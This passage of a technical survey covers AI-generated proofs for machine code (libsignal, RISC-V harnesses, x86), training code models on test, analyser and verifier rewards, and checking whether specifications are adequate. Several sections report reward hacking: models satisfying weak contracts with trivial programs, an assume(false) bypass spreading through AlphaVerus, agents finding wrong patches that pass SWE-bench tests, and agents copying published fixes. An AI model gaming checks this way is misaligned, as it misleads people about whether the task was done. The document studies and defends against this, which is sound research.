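In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points, or harnesses. The 180 million lines average about 750,000 per harness, and together they are 900 times as long as the original seL4 proof. But most of the theorems only rule out crashes, whereas seL4's proof showed that the kernel does what its specification requires.

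The agents also found hundreds of bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. Fuzzing was unlikely to find some of them, such as those triggered only by inputs of tens of megabytes. An agent could make a program crash-free with a patch that removes functionality, so Anthropic and Theorem penalised patches, gave the agent credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for review. The guarantee does not cover the unpatched version of a library.

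The trusted base consists of the harness, the theorem, the models of the processor and Linux, and the Rocq kernel, along with the compiler and computer used to build and run it. Nobody has to read the proofs, because the kernel checks them.

The models cover only single-threaded programs that contain all their libraries. In a passage that Leip quotes, Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM and load the standard C library separately. Lim and colleagues also cite the token cost as an obstacle. If two programs contain the same library, the agent currently cannot simply reuse the library's proof.

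Their main objection is that a harness usually makes one fixed series of calls. They built a small library that reads data in pieces but checks the length of each request against the size of the whole buffer instead of what is left. If a caller reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte buffer, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so a proof that it never crashes is correct even though the library has a bug. To cover such cases, Lim and colleagues wrote harnesses for 29 libraries that can make any permitted series of calls, depending on the input. They published these as challenges, because proving that the harnesses never crash requires reasoning about series of any length.

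### Proving that Signal's messages stay secret

Freedom from crashes is a minimum requirement for a messaging app, whose users mainly need it to keep messages secret. In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, presented proofs of this kind for libsignal, the library that implements the Signal protocol. The protocol has two main parts. In the PQXDH handshake, two people agree on a secret key in a way designed to resist even quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as they exchange messages. The proofs establish four properties:

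| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Handshake secrecy | An attacker who observes the handshake does not learn the key |
| Authentication | Each person is communicating with the holder of the expected identity key |
| Forward secrecy | An attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages |
| Post-compromise security | After a theft, the exchange of new keys makes later messages secure again |

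A script can't generate theorems like these from a fuzz harness, so an agent drafts the specifications in Lean with guidance from human experts, who must approve them. A team of other agents then searches for proofs without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it establishes the approved specification.

The proofs have to connect the mathematics of the protocol, in which people exchange keys and an attacker interferes, to a long series of AArch64 instructions. Cryptographers had already analysed the protocol, but a program can implement a secure protocol incorrectly, for instance by reusing a key it should have deleted. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to link a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic library.

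Security proofs model an attacker in two standard ways. Symbolic proofs assume that encryption is perfect, so only the right key can decrypt a message, and check whether the attacker can still learn the contents by combining messages. Computational proofs allow the attacker to be any efficient algorithm and show that it succeeds with only negligible probability, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard. Nobody has proved that they are, so the secrecy of real messages still depends on that assumption.

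The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. About 26,000 lines, or 0.4%, are specifications and the model of the processor, which people have to trust. The process took four weeks, according to *AlphaProof Code*, a news report on the project (Schock, 2026). To test the system, DeepMind put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is more informative than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which could also mean that the agents were not good enough.

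According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), DeepMind verified a small program rather than the whole app. The program uses libsignal for conversations between two people. The proof does not cover group chats, the rest of the library, the phone's operating system or the screen on which the message appears.

Rechecking proofs of this size also takes powerful hardware. The Xena post describes an attempt to check a different Lean proof, 13 million lines that Anthropic had generated for Fermat's Last Theorem, which failed when the computer ran out of memory. The check succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. Independent checking is therefore possible, but most users will have to rely on someone else to do it.

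### Extending the proofs to x86

Most servers and many personal computers have x86 processors, whose instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 began modeling x86 in mid-September 2026. By the end of October, they had published a Lean model and a proof about a complete x86 program that uses glibc, the usual C library on Linux.

Even a trivial program is complicated in this setting. In Anthropic's RISC-V programs, glibc runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl, a simpler library, before reaching the programmer's first line. glibc also chooses among several versions of common functions to suit the processor. Zellic had to verify a version of `strcmp`, which compares two strings, that has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions and four jumps.

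The theorem covers every run from the moment Linux starts the program until it exits. It states that every run that reaches the programmer's code ends in a specified way. A run may get stuck or crash while glibc is starting, although the theorem limits what the program can do then. The proof also assumes a specific processor model and that Linux never refuses a request for memory. Given these conditions, the result shows that x86 proofs are feasible, but it falls well short of a guarantee for programs as people normally run them.

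The three machine-code projects compare as follows:

| | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code | Zellic and V12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified programs | 239 fuzz harnesses with their libraries | One program that uses libsignal | Small programs, at least one with glibc |
| Processor | RISC-V | AArch64 | x86 |
| Main property | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | Secrecy and authentication of messages | Every run that reaches the main code ends as specified |
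| Source of the specification | Generated from an existing fuzz harness | Written by an agent, with human guidance and approval | Written for each program |
| Proof assistant | Rocq | Lean | Lean |
| Trusted base besides the proof assistant | Harness, theorem, and models of RISC-V and Linux | 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, plus cryptographic assumptions | Theorem, model of x86 and Linux, and assumptions about the machine |

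None of these projects relies on a compiler being correct, but each relies on a model of a processor, and an error in that model could invalidate every proof that uses it. Other projects can reuse the model, so more people have reason to test and review it. Specifications are harder to reuse. Anthropic and Theorem avoided writing them by using only the properties that fuzz harnesses already check, so they could cover 123 libraries. DeepMind proved much more about Signal, but its experts had to approve specifications that apply to a single protocol.

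## Training models on the verdicts of checkers

A checker that runs alongside a model corrects one program at a time, and the model may repeat a mistake in the next one. Developers can also train the model on the checker's verdicts so that it makes fewer mistakes. This training needs no human labelling, because a compiler, test suite, analyser or verifier can check millions of attempts automatically.

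### Turning a verdict into a training signal

Developers train models on checkers' verdicts in two main ways. In rejection sampling, the model makes many attempts at each task, and developers discard those that fail the checker and finetune the model on the rest. In reinforcement learning, every attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more likely and those of low-scoring attempts less likely.

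A simple reward for a program is the share of its tests that it passes, or 0 if it does not run. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares this reward with those of other attempts at the same task:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Attempts with a positive A become more likely. Suppose a model has to write the version of `average` that returns `if_empty` for an empty list. Three tests use lists of one, two and three different positive numbers, and a fourth uses an empty list with `if_empty=None`. None of these attempts is correct:

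| Attempt | Tests passed | Pass-or-fail reward | Graded reward | Graded reward minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return sum(xs) /` | Does not parse | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| `return sum(xs)` | 1 of 4 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| `return sum(xs) / len(xs)` | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.42 |

With a pass-or-fail reward, all three attempts score the same, so the model learns nothing from them. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) identifies this as the main problem on hard tasks, where few attempts pass every test. The graded reward makes the third attempt more likely, even though it crashes on an empty list, until the model happens to write a version that passes the fourth test.

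### From CodeRL to current models

The survey *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (2023) describes early systems such as Seq2SQL, which learned from the results of running its database queries, and CompCoder, which learned from whether its programs compiled. *CodeRL* (2022) trained a 770-million-parameter model on unit test results and added a second network, called a critic, that gave the model more detailed feedback than a single verdict. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) describes two successors. StepCoder began with shorter parts of each task so that some attempts would succeed. RLEF gave the model its test results during training so that it learned to use them in its next attempt.

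Leading developers now use test-based rewards on real software projects. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes building the tasks from changes that programmers made on GitHub. The team separates each change into a fix and its tests, and keeps the task only if the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. The model then has to write its own fix.

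Meta combined both forms of training in its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, according to *CWM* (2025). In reinforcement learning, a fix earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the hidden tests. A failed fix earned 0 if its text was similar enough to the real fix and −1 otherwise. Meta also collected successful sessions and finetuned an earlier version of the model on them. When finetuned without these sessions, the model solved almost no issues in SWE-bench Verified, mainly because of formatting errors. After three rounds of collecting better sessions, it solved 43%.

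### Rewards from static analysers

Passing tests says little about security, so some researchers add an analyser to the reward. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, present REAL, which uses this formula:

r = α · (1 if the analyser raises no alert, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) · (share of tests passed)

A program that does not run gets −1. The weight α sets the balance between the two parts. Yao and colleagues wrote their own taint analysis for the security tasks. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 85 tasks that involve building database queries from user input:

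| Reward used in training | Passed all tests | No alerts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Analyser only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Both | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Training on tests alone made the model better at the task but left nearly all its programs open to SQL injection, according to the analyser. Pasting user input directly into a query is probably the easiest way to pass the tests. The analyser's reward prevented these vulnerabilities but did not improve correctness, which rose only when the reward included tests. The pattern was similar when the type checker Mypy replaced the security analyser. On 519 programming problems, the share of programs without type errors or similar issues rose from 15.8% to 92.3%. The share that passed their tests rose from 59.0% to 66.7%, the same rise as with tests alone.

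The security gains are less certain than they appear in the table, because the same analyser provided the rewards and evaluated the results. The test tasks also came from the same collections as the training tasks, so the experiment does not show how well the model would do on unfamiliar code.

A reward based on an analyser must also discourage the model from writing nothing. In early experiments without tests, the model learned to produce empty programs or comments, which raise no alerts. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) addresses this without tests by also rewarding programs whose length and syntax tree are close to those of a reference. This rules out empty programs, but a program with a similar tree can still do the wrong thing.

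### Training on execution traces

An interpreter can provide much more than a verdict. An execution trace records each line that runs and the values of the variables afterwards. For a loop that averages `[2, 4]`, it might look like this, with two dots for values that have not changed:

```
total = 0                 xs: [2, 4]  total: 0
for x in xs:              xs: ..      total: ..   x: 2
    total = total + x     xs: ..      total: 2    x: ..
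for x in xs:              xs: ..      total: ..   x: 4
    total = total + x     xs: ..      total: 6    x: ..
return total / len(xs)    returns 3.0
```

The model learns to predict the next line a program will run and the values that line produces. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, trained models this way and reached about 80% accuracy at predicting the outputs of short programs. On long runs, models did better when they updated a single record of the current values instead of keeping the whole history.

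Meta used the method on a much larger scale, with traces of more than 120 million Python functions. To measure the effect, its researchers trained 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data. Adding traces raised accuracy at predicting outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%, but did not by itself make the models better at repairing software. They solved 18.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without traces and 18.4% with them. Adding three million recorded sessions of agents working in real projects raised that share to 22.1%. The researchers expect more benefit from models that use predicted traces while reasoning, but have shown only early examples of this.

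### Bootstrapping proofs from almost no data

Rejection sampling is especially useful for languages like Verus, where people have written few proofs for a model to learn from. *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* describes SAFE, which began with Rust programs that had no specifications or proofs:

1. GPT-4o rewrote 21,398 small programs using only features that Verus supports.
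2. GPT-4o, and then a finetuned open model, wrote specifications. SAFE kept those that accepted at least 80% of the known correct outputs and rejected at least 60% of deliberately wrong ones.
3. GPT-4o wrote proofs nonstop for a month, and Verus accepted just over a thousand.
4. The researchers finetuned DeepSeekCoder, a 33-billion-parameter model, on the accepted proofs. It then wrote more proofs, Verus selected the correct ones, and the cycle repeated.

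SAFE also used failed proofs. When the model eventually proved a program, each earlier failure became a training example containing the wrong proof, Verus's error message and the correct proof. On 139 tasks with human-written specifications, the original model solved 9.4% on the first attempt. This rose to 32.4%, 42.5% and 43.2% over three rounds. With ten attempts and up to a hundred repairs per task, the final model solved 70.5%.

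Specification quality mattered even though Verus had checked every proof. Skipping the specification filter for part of the data in the last round reduced first-attempt success from 43.2% to 30.2%. Weak specifications often have trivial proofs, from which the model learns little.

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) used a similar cycle but did not change the model's weights. Llama 3.1 70B translated Dafny programs into Verus and repaired them using Verus's errors. The system saved successful translations in a collection and drew examples from it for later prompts. With these examples and a search through possible repairs, the model's success rate at writing verified programs from specifications rose from 11.8% to 32.9% on 85 tasks. The collection also raised GPT-4o's success rate from 27.1% to 37.7%, so a team can reuse it with another model.

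The cycle can also spread cheating. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed their filters, one program that used `assume(false)` to bypass the proof entered the collection, and soon almost every new program used the same trick. The filters searched for such commands and had a model compare each translation with the original. Another model tried to satisfy each new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty list. If it succeeded, AlphaVerus discarded the translation.

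### Graded rewards from a verifier

A verifier is attractive as a source of rewards because it covers every input that the precondition allows, so a model cannot succeed by handling only the tested cases. But a pass-or-fail verdict is a poor signal when almost every proof fails. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, therefore give credit for each part of a proof. In simplified form, their score is:

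s = Ω − 1 (if the specification changed) − 3 (if the proof contains a bypass) + 2 (if the program verifies without either)

Ω is a weighted share, from 0 to 1, of the conditions that the verifier did not report as failed. When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have the most weight. The number of conditions is fixed before the model starts, so the model cannot raise its score by adding trivial invariants. A program gets at most 0 if it weakens the specification and at most −2 if it assumes what it should prove. Otherwise, a partial proof gets between 0 and 1 and a complete one between 2 and 3.

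Partial credit measures how much the verifier can prove, which may not match how close the code is to being correct. If only the two postconditions of `Max` counted, a method that always returned the first element would get 0.5, because that element is in the list. A correct loop without invariants would get 0, because Dafny could prove neither postcondition. Ma and colleagues reduce this problem with a second model trained only to write annotations. They replace the annotations in each submission with this model's and count the higher of the scores before and after the replacement.

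The table shows results for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on DafnyBench tasks kept out of training:

| Training | Annotations for finished code | Code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Finetuning on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Training with the graded reward still reached 88.7% on code and proof without the annotation model. Finetuning on finished proofs made the model worse, probably because they do not show how to recover from a failed attempt. The scores for all the trained models are somewhat optimistic, since the researchers chose the best version of each model by its score on these same tasks.

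Some of the skill carried over to unfamiliar tasks. On HumanEval problems, which were not in the training data, success at writing code and proof rose from 67.9% to 92.4% in Dafny. In Verus, whose language and verifier were also new to the model, it rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

The evidence that this training also improves ordinary code is weaker. In another experiment, the model had to repair real Python projects and also prove a separate small program that captured the required behaviour. The share of repairs that passed the projects' hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, but the reward included those tests, so the gain may not come from the proofs. The trained model proved 88.1% of the small programs, well above its success rate on the repairs, because a proof about the small program does not establish that the repair is correct.

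### Satisfying the checker without doing the task

Training on a verifier also teaches the model to exploit weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems in Dafny. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it failed to compile, changed the contract or bypassed the verifier. The average reward on new problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

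Much of this progress came from programs that met their contracts without solving the intended problem. One contract required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. Another contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Both programs met their contracts, so the verifier correctly accepted them, and no check for bypasses would have caught them.

Tan then used a language model to remove tasks with weak, revealing or very easy specifications, which left 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks. During training on these, the average reward rose to only 0.247 and later fell to 0.097. Training worked better when the model could make up to four attempts, read Dafny's errors between them, and receive a smaller reward the later it succeeded. With this setup, the share of programs that verified rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

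The incentive to game the checker is even stronger if the model writes the specification itself, because a specification that is always true is easy to verify and would score higher than a meaningful one whose proof fails. *SpecRL* (2026) therefore gives no reward for specifications that are always true.

Tests have similar gaps. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had models search for wrong patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 found one for 22.4% of 49 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%. These rates measure how often a model can exploit the tests when it tries. In a sample of rewarded attempts from an NVIDIA training collection, only 2.3% were wrong fixes. The researchers also wrote new tests that blocked 290 of the 324 wrong fixes they had confirmed in another collection.

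Agents can also pass good tests by finding the answer instead of working it out. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that some agents obtained the published fix for a bug, and *Maco-RL* (2026) found that models recovered solutions from a project's history or leftover copies of its code. Both teams removed this material from the training environments. Maco-RL's developers also restored protected test files before scoring, and MiMo's developers audited the agents' behaviour throughout training.

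The Qwen team measured how much such monitoring helps. Their monitor examined everything an agent did and reduced the reward if it had looked for the original fix or used another known shortcut. A reviewing agent regularly searched for new shortcuts to add to the list. These are averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
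| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The unmonitored model looks better on the tests alone, but the monitored model solved far more tasks legitimately. The monitor used in training also judged which solutions were legitimate, so any shortcut it missed counts as legitimate. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, which is consistent with the newer Claude model's higher success rate at finding wrong patches.

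### Checking during training or at run time

Training with a checker takes a lot of computation up front, but then each new program needs no extra analysis. Tan's first training run alone made about 200,000 calls to Dafny. Using a checker at run time means running it for every program. Even those of Lunghi and colleagues' methods that used few extra tokens reran Semgrep after each new line.

Only a check on the finished program can provide a guarantee. After training with REAL, the 7-billion-parameter model still wrote programs that triggered alerts on 17% of the tasks in a broader security benchmark. A team that wants verified code therefore has to run the verifier even after training, which mainly reduces the number of attempts needed.

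A strong general model may not need special training. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, gave Claude Fable 5 a system for running many agents and Lean checks in parallel. Without further training, the model proved or disproved the statement in all 189 VERINA tasks. But the hardest proofs across their benchmarks took more than 300 agents, and on a new set of 2,000 statements about translated Rust programs, the model proved only 52.7% within 30 minutes each. Training can make a smaller and cheaper model competitive on a narrow task. Ma and colleagues' model came close to Claude Opus 4.7 at writing verified Dafny code (93.5% against 97.6%) but stayed well behind at adding annotations to finished code (76.7% against 95.4%).

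Rules are also easier to change at run time than trained models. If a Semgrep rule wrongly flags the address that a server needs, a developer can switch the rule off for that project. A model trained on the rule may keep removing the address until someone trains it again. AlphaVerus avoids this problem because developers can replace its stored examples without retraining the model.

Teams can also use the same checker in training and at run time. For security, as with repair loops, they then need a separate test or analyser to evaluate the result.

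## Whether the specification says what was wanted

A model trained on a verifier's verdicts may learn to exploit weak contracts, but a contract can also be wrong when nobody is trying to cheat. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Both of these Dafny methods are supposed to return the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method MaxA(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int) { m := 0; }
method MaxB(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int) ensures m >= 0 { m := 0; }
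```

Dafny accepts both `MaxA` and `MaxB`, although they return 0 for `[5, 3, 7]`. `MaxA` has no postcondition, so Dafny has nothing to prove about the result. `MaxB`'s postcondition is too weak, because both 0 and 7 satisfy it.

A specification can also fall short in three other ways:

- **The precondition is too strong.** If the contract allowed only lists with one element, a method that always returned the first element would verify. Verified callers would have to prove that their lists have one element, but unverified code could pass any list. If no input satisfies the precondition, every program meets the contract.
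- **The contract describes the wrong requirement.** Suppose a railway records a cancelled train as a delay of 999 minutes and wants to know the longest delay among the trains that ran. A contract for the largest number in the list is precise, but it describes a different result.
- **The model of the machine or environment leaves something out.** CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, for example, did not limit the size of the numbers stored inside certain instructions.

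The CompCert example comes from *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026), which also describes a weak specification in IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. The system carried out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. When researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, the faulty system still verified. A later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems.

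### Verified programs with no contract to meet

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single figure for "verified" programs hides three separate questions:

1. Does the verifier accept the program?
2. Does at least one postcondition refer to a predicate or function defined in the specification? A script can check this in under 10 milliseconds.
3. Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

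`MaxA` and `MaxB` pass only the first check. If the method's postcondition used a predicate `MaxCorrect`, defined in the specification as `m >= 0`, the program would also pass the second check, but it could still return 0.

They applied the first two checks to a pipeline that other researchers had published in 2025. A model writes a program in Dafny, and Dafny's compiler then translates it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues ran the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7, ten times for each problem in three collections:

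| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The prompt probably explains much of the gap. Its example, which the 2025 researchers wrote, has a method without a postcondition and lists the expected outputs in `expect` statements. Dafny assumes these statements are true while verifying and checks them only when the program runs. For most programs, the proofs therefore covered matters such as whether loops end, but not whether the results were right. Most of the programs did work, though, since 92.6% of those for HumanEval passed the basic tests.

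Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing reference does not necessarily make a contract empty. The postcondition `r == 2 * x` fully describes a function that doubles a number, but it fails the second check because it names no predicate. A postcondition that does name one passes even if the predicate is always true. The 1.9% therefore does not measure the share of meaningful contracts. The 5.3% is a safer upper limit on that share, because the other accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition.

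The researchers' own pipeline, VCG, rejects any component whose postconditions are not tied to the specification. They used it to produce Rust programs and ran hidden tests on those in which every component had passed verification. On MBPP-Rust, a set of basic programming problems, 124 of 1,080 programs (11.5%) failed. On problems from the website LeetCode, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. The failures could come from a bad specification, the translation into Rust, the code that connects a program to its tests, or the tests themselves.

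A program can also pass its tests when its specification is bad. Of the 1,316 LeetCode programs that verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) had specifications that met the standard of VeriContest, the benchmark that supplied the problems. The hidden tests missed most of the faulty specifications.

### How well models write specifications

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) requires a precondition to allow exactly the right inputs and a postcondition to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Given one attempt at each of the 1,006 problems in the current version, GPT-5.5 wrote correct Rust code from the description 97.5% of the time but a correct specification only 57.2% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 came second on both, with 95.4% and 27.2%.

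Agents that can test their drafts may do better. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, gave agents up to 75 minutes and $2.50 for each of 581 specifications based on programming contest problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8%, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. The researchers illustrate the possible errors with a program that has to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number is missing:

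| Error in the specification | Effect |
|---|---|
| The precondition requires each number to be larger than the one before | Excludes valid lists with repeated numbers |
| The precondition checks only the length of the list | Allows unsorted lists |
| The postcondition does not allow −1 | Rejects the right answer when the number is missing |
| The postcondition accepts any position of the number | Accepts wrong answers when the number is repeated |

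The third error is the easiest to notice because a correct program fails to verify. The last error is more dangerous because the verifier accepts a wrong program without warning.

Models often write wrong specifications for problems they can solve. Agarwal and colleagues examined 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification and found that it solved 153 of them in Python. It also judged its own specifications unreliably, approving 49 (25.7%) of the 191 that compiled but failed a test.

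When developers ask a model for a contract, it rarely writes a completely empty one. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 programs that Verus had accepted together with contracts written by models that are now old. About 1.4% of the contracts had a postcondition that was always true, but just 42.3% passed all the checks, which included tests and a proof that the contract was equivalent to a reference. One contract, for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection, required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection, so for the lists `[1, 2]` and `[3]` it would accept `[9]`.

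The true share of good contracts may be higher than 42.3%. More than half of the contracts that failed a check did so only because Verus could not prove a comparison with the reference, and this may be a limitation of the prover. The references can also be wrong. The researchers flagged 61 of the 762 references as suspicious and judged 36 of those probably defective. One, for finding the smallest number in an array, did not require the result to be in the array. All 11 accepted programs for that task had contracts that included this requirement. After the researchers corrected the reference, 10 of the 11 contracts matched it.

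Models may also copy mistakes from the code into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on faulty C programs paired with their requirements. The models wrote a valid specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of these programs. When a specification would have let the faulty program verify, it was usually because the model had followed the code, not because it had written something too weak. A team that wants to find bugs in existing code should therefore be wary of specifications that a model derives from that code.

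Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, found almost the opposite problem, in which models usually kept the intended behaviour but could not satisfy the verifier. VeriFast checks C programs using separation logic, which lets a specification state which parts of memory a function may use. This takes many annotations. In the paper's example, a 16-line function that adds an item to the end of a list needs 34 lines of annotations.

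One study tested ten models in a pilot and then gave the best three all 303 functions. Each function came with a description of its behaviour, either in English or in one of two formal versions. The models preserved the intended behaviour in 91.0% of the code and about 92% of the contracts, the latter partly because the formal versions gave them most of the contract. VeriFast verified only 31.4% of the functions. In a sample of failures, 94% of the errors came from gaps in knowledge specific to verifiers like VeriFast, for instance about syntax or memory, rather than from faulty general logic. The best model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now old.

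Newer models have largely solved the problem of proving that short programs meet their specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues translated VeriContest's code and specifications into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every theorem for all 1,007 problems then in the benchmark. The work took about 35 hours, and the median cost per proof was $1.20. Experts had already reviewed the original specifications, so the model did not have to decide what the programs should do. GPT-5.5 has the best published score for writing those specifications, 57.2%, but it is an older model and had one attempt, so current agents may do better.

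### Running the postcondition on right and wrong outputs

A postcondition can be tested much like a program. Xie and colleagues do this with a tool called Post2Exe:

1. A model writes a program that generates valid inputs. Verus checks that everything it generates satisfies the precondition.
2. A trusted solution runs on these inputs to produce right outputs.
3. Faulty versions of the solution produce wrong outputs. A model writes some of these versions, and a mutation tool makes others. If there are too few wrong outputs, a script alters right ones directly.
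4. Post2Exe translates the postcondition into a Rust program that returns true or false.
5. This program runs on all the examples. If it accepts a wrong output, the postcondition is too weak. If it rejects a right output, the postcondition is too strict or simply wrong.

In one LeetCode problem, a function has to return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is missing. The original postcondition accepted the output `[-9, -8]` because it did not require each position to be either −1 or at least 0. The researchers fixed it by adding that requirement.

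Post2Exe could translate 85% of the benchmark's postconditions. The rest included statements about unlimited ranges of values, which a program cannot check one by one, so people reviewed them. The tool found 60 incomplete postconditions, even though the researchers' procedure had already included an expert review.

Like any test, this method covers only the examples it runs. In VerusEval, similar tests rejected 23.6% of the contracts of verified programs, but Verus could prove only 63.2% of the remaining contracts equivalent to the reference. When the researchers made 943 known changes to good contracts, the tests detected 81.8% of the changes but missed all 72 that made a postcondition stronger, because the program also met the stronger version.

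Post2Exe also needs a trusted solution to produce the right outputs. A team writing a new program usually doesn't have one, but it can work out a few examples by hand or take them from the requirements.

### Comparing the code, the documentation and the contract

Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, present a method that needs no reference contract, but it does need a precise description in English. It takes a program's code, contract and documentation, and tests whether each can be reconstructed from the others. For a function that returns the largest number in an array, the checks are:

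1. Dafny verifies the code against the contract.
2. GPT-4 writes new code from the contract alone. The new and old code must give the same outputs on a set of inputs.
3. GPT-4 writes new code from the documentation, with the same comparison.
4. GPT-4 writes a new contract from the documentation. Dafny must prove that it is equivalent to the original.
5. GPT-4 writes new documentation from the contract, and a separate call to the model judges whether it means the same as the original.
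6. GPT-4 writes new documentation from the code, with the same judgement.

In the second step, the researchers rename the function from `maxArray` to `foo` so that the model cannot infer its purpose from the name. If the postcondition were only `m >= 0`, nothing would lead the model to write a maximum function, so the comparison would probably fail.

In 2023, Clover accepted 87% of the correct programs in a small collection of textbook examples and none of the deliberately wrong ones. It also found six incorrect programs in an existing human-written collection. Longer programs would be harder to reconstruct and compare.

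A shared misunderstanding can pass every one of Clover's checks, just as it can when one model writes both code and tests. Clover is therefore most useful when a person has written or carefully read the documentation.

### Changing the program to test its specification

Mutation analysis, which teams also use to evaluate tests, can show whether a specification is strong enough. A tool makes a small change to the program and runs the verifier with the original contract. If the verifier accepts a change that alters the program's results, the contract does not fully determine those results.

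*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) gives the example of a method that returns the numbers two arrays have in common. Its contract requires every number in the result to be in both arrays but does not require every common number to be in the result. If a tool deletes the code that adds numbers to the result, the method always returns an empty list and still verifies.

One tool looks for weak specifications by making 40 kinds of change to programs and checking whether the verifier still accepts them. Its developers ran it on 794 real Dafny programs and examined 284 of the accepted changes by hand, which led them to five weak specifications. Many other accepted changes were false alarms because they did not alter the program's behaviour.

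DafnyCert removes these false alarms by looking for an input on which the original and changed programs give different results. In one case, a method had to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its postcondition was only `result >= 0`. DafnyCert replaced the whole method with `result := 0`, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original method returned 462 and the replacement returned 0. Anyone can rerun this example to confirm that the contract is weak.

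DafnyCert can also prove that a contract is strong. Let P be the precondition and Q the postcondition. The contract is strong if:

for every input x that satisfies P, exactly one output y satisfies Q(x, y)

To test this, DafnyCert generates a small program that calls the method twice with the same input and uses Dafny to try to prove that the results are equal. The proof relies only on the method's contract, so it can succeed only if the contract allows a single result for that input. The full contract for `Max` passes because if m₁ and m₂ are both in the list and neither is smaller than any element, then m₁ ≥ m₂ and m₂ ≥ m₁, so they are equal.

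The researchers applied these definitions to 3,910 methods from two existing collections. In the larger collection, a model had written one specification meant to be strong and one meant to be weak for each problem. Among that collection's files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak.

Some tasks have several right answers, so a weak contract is sometimes appropriate. A strong contract can also describe the wrong result. For example, if the user wanted the largest number in a list, a contract for the smallest would be just as strong as the correct one. Somebody still has to compare the contract with what the user wanted.

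### Reading a short specification

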